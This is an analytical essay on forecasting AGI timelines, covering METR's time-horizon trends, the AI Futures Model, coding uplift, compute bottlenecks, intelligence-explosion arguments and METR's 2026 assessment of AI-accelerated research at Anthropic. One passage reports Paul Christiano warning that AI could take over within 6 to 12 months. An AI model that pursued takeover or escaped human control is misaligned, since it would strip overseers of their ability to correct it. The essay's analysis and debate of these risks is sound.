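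The best evidence for a wider trend is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, although much of the data was less reliable than for software. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If every field improves at the same pace, a field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's will reach any given horizon 6.6 doublings after software does. That lag is a little over two years if the doubling time is four months, and almost four years if it is seven.

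## Modelling how AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters modelled the arrival of AGI before they had useful trends in capability to extend. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution was 2050, which she had moved to about 2040 by 2022. Later models kept her method of estimating the compute that AGI needs, but added AI's contribution to research. Tom Davidson's model originally gave 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's model, GATE, gives 2034.

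AI's contribution to AI research matters because its effects could compound. If AI does part of the research, the next model arrives sooner. That model is better, so it does more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

AI that speeds up AI research won't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Suppose a model takes 12 months to build, and each new model makes research 30% faster. If every model needs the same amount of research, the next three take 9.2, 7.1 and 5.5 months. If each needs 30% more research than the one before, they take 12 months each. If each needs 50% more, they take 13.8, 16.0 and 18.4 months, so progress slows even as AI helps more.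 Without any help from AI, the last of those models would have taken more than 40 months. AI can therefore make AGI arrive much sooner without causing an explosion.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The best-known current model of this feedback is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. It measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company that triples its training compute and finds algorithms that need a third as much calculation has nine times the effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and one estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At those rates, effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold a year.

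Three things determine how fast the software improves. Coding labour is the combined output of human engineers and AI agents, and more of it lets a company set up experiments faster. Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Experiment compute is the supply of chips for testing ideas. The resulting discoveries raise effective compute, which makes the next AI better at both coding and research taste.

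As AI gets better at coding, further improvements in coding speed up research less, because experiments have to wait for chips. After AC, most further acceleration has to come from research taste. In the fastest simulations, taste alone can sustain the acceleration. Each doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than the next doubling requires, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This happened in 38% of simulations with the original settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors.

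Only some of the model's settings come from data, and the authors say the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjust the results by judgement. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings put AC in late 2030, but he set his own median at mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. That adjustment of about a year and a half was as large as the revision he made the following April in response to new evidence.

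The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, so it is hard for an outsider to see what drives the result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with eight. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. Its author concludes that extremely powerful AI could arrive on "medium" timelines even without the full coding automation and superhuman taste that produce the AI Futures Model's fastest results. A date in the early 2030s therefore does not depend on the more complicated model, although it still depends on continued growth in compute.

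### Three ways to find the date of AC

The December 2025 version of the model estimated the date of AC by extrapolating METR's time horizons until they seemed long enough for an AI to replace a company's engineers. Nobody knows how long that is. Daniel Kokotajlo first required a horizon of three years at 80% success, then cut this to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to AC. They added two other methods, based on coding uplift and on revenue.

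Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method extends the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a gain that doubles every five months, and AC at an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 doublings, or about 4.25, which at five months each comes to 21 months and puts AC in spring 2028. Other plausible inputs give quite different dates:

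| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every | Uplift at AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The two lowest starting values come from a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The highest comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, and may be too high because people tend to overestimate how much a tool speeds them up. The choice among these estimates of current uplift moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years.

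Estimates of the doubling time also rely on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the last survey coincided with Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. The doubling time is still correct if staff exaggerate the gain by the same factor in every survey, but too short if growing enthusiasm has made them exaggerate more. Kokotajlo used five months, mainly out of respect for colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

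The main attraction of the method is that the forecast date depends little on the uplift chosen as the threshold for AC. The full model put AC at an uplift of 32 in the median case, and using that instead of 20 adds less than four months. With time horizons, by contrast, forecasters can easily differ by a factor of ten or more about the level that AC requires.

The revenue method fits a curve relating the leading AI company's annual revenue to the ECI. So far, that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster then guesses how much annual revenue a company would have when it reached AC. This is the weakest of the three methods because revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of doing research.

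Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for AC from all three and took this as some reason for confidence. He chose the inputs before seeing the results, but he chose all of them himself. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

### How the dates moved, and how a newspaper date goes stale

The group moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier dates during 2026. The dates below are medians, except for the original *AI 2027* model, where they show the range of results it gave with median settings.

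| Forecast made | Full automation of coding | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: 2027 to 2028 (model), 2030 (Lifland) | 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | AC: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) | December 2030 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | About mid-2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

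The original model's superhuman coder is a somewhat harder milestone than AC, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable. With median settings, the December model put the superhuman coder in 2032, a delay of three to five years. The authors attribute more of the delay to better modelling than to new evidence. They had assumed that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate all of the coding, and they now expected a smaller speedup.

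AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier in April 2026, citing METR's faster trend on its new tasks and strong results from newly tested models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for AC from three years to one, based on his impression of one model rather than a measurement. This removed about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each accounts for about six months, or roughly a third of the change in his date.

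The August forecasts also state that they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which the earlier forecasts had left unclear. The earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the authors admitted that some of them had been assuming none. For any author who had allowed for slowdowns, the new condition could explain part of the change between April and August. The August forecasts were soon out of date, because even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a chance of less than 4% to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's evidence in November.

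Newspapers have had trouble keeping up, partly because the group forecasts several milestones at once. On 12 October, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. As Voss explains further down, the 2034 date was for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. That forecast was also nine months old. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been December 2030 in January, and he had moved it earlier twice by October. The date in the headline was about five years later than his median for AGI at the time.

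### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. One of its main objections was to a version of the time-horizon trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The blogger argued that this curve had little evidence to support it, fitted past data badly, and made the forecast almost independent of what AI could currently do.

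The last objection is easy to check. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months. An AI with a horizon of 15 minutes would need 28 months to reach a horizon of one working month. An AI with a horizon of one second, which is 900 times shorter, would need 39 months, only 11 more. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the second AI would be 44 months behind the first.

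The AI Futures Project kept a faster-than-exponential trend in its December model, though users can choose a plain exponential. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point. That is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen, but it doesn't help predict when. By August 2026 the project agreed that disagreements about the curve's shape could lead to "vastly different predictions". It gave more weight to coding uplift, in part because the shape of that trend matters less, and this partly answers titotal's objection.

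### When experiments run short of chips

A company could run a million copies of an excellent AI researcher and still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

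A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is labour, both human and AI. θ sets the scale. When φ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as the algorithms get better. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Compute and labour combine in a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

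Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, research needs both, and adding labour alone eventually achieves nothing. (At σ = 1 the function becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).) The table shows how many times research effort grows when compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight:

| σ | 20 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
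|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 32 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 266 |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, this gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that compute readily substitutes for labour. But the models also grew, so if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models, each experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. The same data then give a σ of about zero, meaning that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

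The data cannot show which reading is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. If that ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

Whether software alone could cause an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which is possible on the available evidence. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1, which would mean human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

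A low σ is less of an obstacle to AGI by 2032 than to an explosion. In the first row of the table, AI labour still doubles research effort, and with a λ of 1 this would double the pace at which algorithms improve. The ceiling could also rise. Researchers often test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones, and Whitfill and Wu assume in their calculation that AI will be no better at this than people. An AI with better taste might learn as much from an experiment a tenth of the size, and could then run ten times as many on the same chips. Lifland also expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments.

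People could become a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does more work per chip from AI that can take over tasks only people could do before. Its model treats research tasks as complements, so a huge supply of AI programmers cannot compensate for one step that still has to wait for a person. The most important factor in such a model is how quickly the list of human-only tasks shrinks. A company might therefore see large gains in coding but only modest gains in research until AI can do the last few tasks.

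### When ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. In farming, chip-making and other industries, a steady rate of progress has required more and more research.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this doubt into something measurable. Their model asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. For that to happen, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

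(return to research) × (effect of AI's abilities on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities) > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. For the return to research they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. For the effect of algorithms on abilities, measured on the ECI, they use 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The remaining quantity then has to be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, so one more ECI point has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

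The best available estimate is that engineers get 9% faster with each point that AI models gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up, which is 9% a point, compounded. On these figures, the loop has a bit more than half the strength it needs.

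The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and if the true figure were two, the gain would be only 4% a point. But they also list a newer estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% gain exceeds it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they expect each new point to add more than the last. The loop was too weak in their September calculation, but it may no longer be too weak in 2028.

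### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model but is much more sceptical, estimating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With Cunningham and colleagues' other inputs unchanged, a loop that weak implies that AI made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. This is far below what Anthropic's staff reported, but it overlaps with the 1.4 to 2 that technical workers reported to METR. It may also be closer to the right quantity, since speeding up engineers does not speed up experiments as much. Much of the disagreement between Naam and his opponents is about how much AI has raised research productivity, which AI companies could measure and publish.

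Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the rest of Naam's case. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's November report on Anthropic has since challenged this last claim, but Naam's other claims do not depend on it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but still find that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

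Naam mainly addresses whether progress would run away, and he still expects it to be incredibly rapid by the standards of almost any other technology. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) similarly argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. Neither view rules out AGI by 2032, but both count most heavily against forecasts in which a few months of automated research replace many years of ordinary progress.

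In defence of the feedback argument, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. That could be true even if the loop is too weak today, while people still do much of the work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that if software improvements could not sustain an explosion, AI might also improve chip design and then chip production. Those loops are slower because they require building factories, so they support forecasts for the 2030s more than forecasts for 2028.

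In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes how quickly AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving famous mathematical problems. He argues that AI is also well suited to AI research, because in both fields results are easy to check, and persistence and wide knowledge are useful. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, though earlier in the year he thought that was most of a decade away. The analogy with mathematics works well for small improvements that a quick test can confirm, but less well for ideas that show their value only in a large training run, which takes far more compute than checking a proof.

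An explosion also requires each round of AI improving AI to take less time than the last. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can become infinite only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a new model currently takes months. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its forecasting model until August 2026, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

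### From better research to general ability

Even a strong feedback loop might not lead directly to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while the resulting AI got better mainly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Such progress could still extend to other fields, for instance if an AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

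The same problem can arise inside AI research. Suppose training has two necessary parts, each accounting for half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that part free, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. At first it would look like the beginning of an explosion, and a forecaster who extended the trend from that period would predict a date that was much too early.

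The AI Futures Model describes its translation from ability at AI research to general ability as very rough, so its dates for TED-AI are less reliable than its dates for AC. Kokotajlo nevertheless gives a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion with that result at around 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

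## Judging the November 2026 evidence that AI research is speeding up

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders from METR examine its internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. The METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free AI use, which it used mostly to analyse the data. The team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

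### Twice as fast, on tasks with clear answers

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make 1.9 too high, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which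 would probably make 1.4 too low.

The estimate also depends on internal models that the public has not seen. The public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule that out. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a middle reading fits the scores quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Two of the internal models also share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the current pace of 29 points a year. They are probably versions of the same underlying models, so they add less evidence than separate models would.

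METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind those last judgements. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, and Cotra notes that they cover the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR kept the right to disclose which findings depended on hidden material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also warned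 that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

News reports left out some of these caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention well-specified tasks. Newsroom America said AI may be doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress, which credits AI with all of the acceleration instead of about 80% of it.

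### How "twice as fast" becomes 1.7

Five days later, the AI Futures Project announced that these figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. A short calculation gives the same number. Only the part of the pace above the old rate counts as acceleration, and AI gets credit for 80% of that part:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The result is sensitive to both inputs:

| Overall pace, compared with before | If AI explains 50% of the increase | If AI explains 80% |
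|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. He was nearly correct if the right overall figure is the 1.4 for all developers, but far too low if it is 1.9. The calculation also mixes two periods, since 1.9 is an average over the year from October 2025 and the 80% refers to the acceleration at the end of that year.

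### Six routes to a superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November is mostly about when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 comes from the same update. They said METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change, and calculated that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

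They used several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
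| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method gives two dates, July and September. One date comes from using single best guesses for the inputs and the other from using a range of values, and both assume that automation brings no further acceleration. The fourth method gives December if staff accurately report their own speed-up, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until twelve months ago.

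Agreement among the six is weaker support than it looks because they share data. The second and one version of the fourth rely on staff reports of their own speed-up, and the first and last rely on the faster pace that METR measured. In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This extrapolation also uses Anthropic's automation data, so it is not a separate confirmation.

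The February date deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues admit that, before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. Filtering keeps only the few runs that reached it. In the median run that remained, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That fits poorly with METR's November tests, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the tests covered only public models. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the model gave later dates.

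Filtering also treats the 1.7 as a fact, although it is an uncertain estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the acceleration is that large, and thinks METR's findings are ten times as likely if the acceleration is that large than if it is smaller. Her probability rises to about 29%. For it to reach 80%, the findings would have to be 96 times as likely. She could reasonably start higher if she distrusted the model behind the 4%, but then she should also distrust the model's February date. The group looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusions.

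### Who moved, and on which milestone

Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better software. If compute stays on trend and overall progress doubles, software has to do more than double its pace. It must go three times as fast if it normally supplies half of progress, or two and a half times if it supplies two-thirds. She uses two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
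2. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to hold the new pace keeps growing. After several months of this, the figure might be about ten.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense means that each researcher does ten days of work, including the thinking and the meetings, every day, which is different from having ten times as many staff. Anthropic's employees reported something similar in informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, where the reported speed-up from the latest model reached twelvefold in October.

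Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that this help compounds. She presents it as the result of a naive calculation, not as her median forecast. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own policy threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded on a related point, calling it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

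Others changed their forecasts for different milestones. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, told Dwarkesh Patel that progress was on course to be very rapid very soon, and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz, who reports this, accepts the direction of the new forecasts but worries that some people are revising theirs too far and too fast.

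| Person | Milestone | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and co-authors | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| The same | TED-AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a naive extrapolation |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

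Christiano warns about what could happen, so his warning cannot be averaged with dates by which something probably will happen. Patel's milestone resembles TED-AI, and his date is up to three years later than the dates in the AI Futures Project's range. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

The most detailed objection came from Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings but changed his mind within three weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but not experiment compute, which Cotra's calculation assumes stayed on trend. In a model by Greenblatt, experiment compute at twice its trend level would alone make the overall pace 1.24 times as fast. Dividing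 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 for everything else, including AI.

Tadepalli considers such an increase extremely likely. When AI makes researchers more productive, each can make good use of more chips, so a sensible company gives them more. This argument partly supports the other side, because the extra chips are then an indirect effect of AI. But the distinction still matters for a forecast, because better models can keep raising researchers' output, while a company can move chips from other uses into experiments only until it runs short of chips to move.

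A second explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. After METR's assessment, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the best ECI scores had started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That speed-up came from OpenAI. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's change to AI agents, which were too weak at the time to have caused it.

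Epoch AI's analysis of earlier data fits this account. On the three measures that had sped up, two separate straight lines fit the data best, which suggests a single change of pace, apparently caused by reasoning models. A feedback loop should instead produce a slope that keeps getting steeper. The catch-up account would also help explain the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers, since their earlier pace already reflected the 2024 speed-up.

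METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, but it claims that AI is now the main reason the pace has continued. The evidence for that claim is redacted, so outsiders can't choose between the two accounts on this point.

### How much faster researchers really work

Cotra's tenfold figure and the twelvefold poll support each other only if the poll is believable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold "serial labour acceleration" as one where a company would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but staff who do four hours of work in every hour. Greenblatt thought even a fourfold acceleration very unlikely when Anthropic reported it, and wrote that believing it would radically shorten his timelines.

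Tadepalli applied the same definition to a sevenfold acceleration, the figure from his explainer. If research were speeding up that much, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. The 98% follows if research speed rises with the square root of headcount. Keeping 2% of the staff, or one fiftieth, would then slow research by a factor of the square root of 50, which is about seven.

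OpenAI asked its researchers almost exactly this question. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep the best current AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, that is an acceleration of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. The 1.3 leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the comparison is not quite fair to the higher figures. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher, but not by much.

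People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are hard to trust. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's assessment in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a working week without AI, yet he would not claim a fivefold speed-up across all his work. He also suspects that people who happily report being 12 times as productive would hesitate to say 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work.

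Counts of code are less subjective but no easier to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, calculated that researchers therefore became more than twice as productive, if each line is as good as before. OpenAI's data from November make that inference look doubtful. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's charts as showing that use of coding tools has grown roughly tenfold since July and code per person has risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Research could still have sped up if the experiments have become larger or better chosen, but otherwise OpenAI is producing much more code without learning much more from it.

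OpenAI's own position is in between. In September it announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. It thought agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but expected overall progress to lag behind the growth in its code and experiments. Udinmwen reports that by November its heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. The company still described people as central to the work.

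Google DeepMind's recovery also counts against the view that internal AI now decides which company leads. Six months ago its public models were far behind. By late November its Gemini 4 models were competitive again, although its measurements of research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI's help is not yet critical to staying at the frontier, but he concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

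*AI 2027* can look too slow or too fast depending on the measure. The AI Futures Project puts Anthropic's AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Naam looked at the length of real research task that AI completes with 80% success, and found that the scenario overstated it by a factor of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. The comparisons cover different companies and quantities, so both may be right. But in the scenario, AI speeds up research because it can do long tasks reliably, and nobody has yet shown publicly how Anthropic could achieve the speedup without that reliability.

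### From AI research to every other field

Even if METR is entirely right, AI would still have to get from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli argues that people with long timelines mostly doubt this later step, because they think AI will need data from fields such as law or medicine that an AI researcher cannot produce by working on AI. METR measured progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, so its findings give these people no reason to change their minds about that step.

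The reply is that a company would put a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to work on this problem. Mowshowitz expects a company with SAR to use it to build better AI and reach TED-AI quickly. The AI Futures Project's numbers also depend heavily on a quick step from SAR to TED-AI. If an author gives SAR a 70% chance in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance by the end of that year, TED-AI must follow within months in about 70% of the cases where SAR arrives. Someone who accepts the 70% for SAR but gives such a quick step only a 25% chance would give TED-AI about 18%.

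The philosopher Dan Williams makes a broader objection in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), which separates the direction of a claim from its speed and scale. He doubts that AI will automate AI research, become superhuman and transform the world all within a few years, partly because such large, fast changes hardly ever happen. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and the effects more gradual. He finds none of them decisive, so he wants sceptics to allow that the early forecasts might be right and to consider that possibility in collective decisions.

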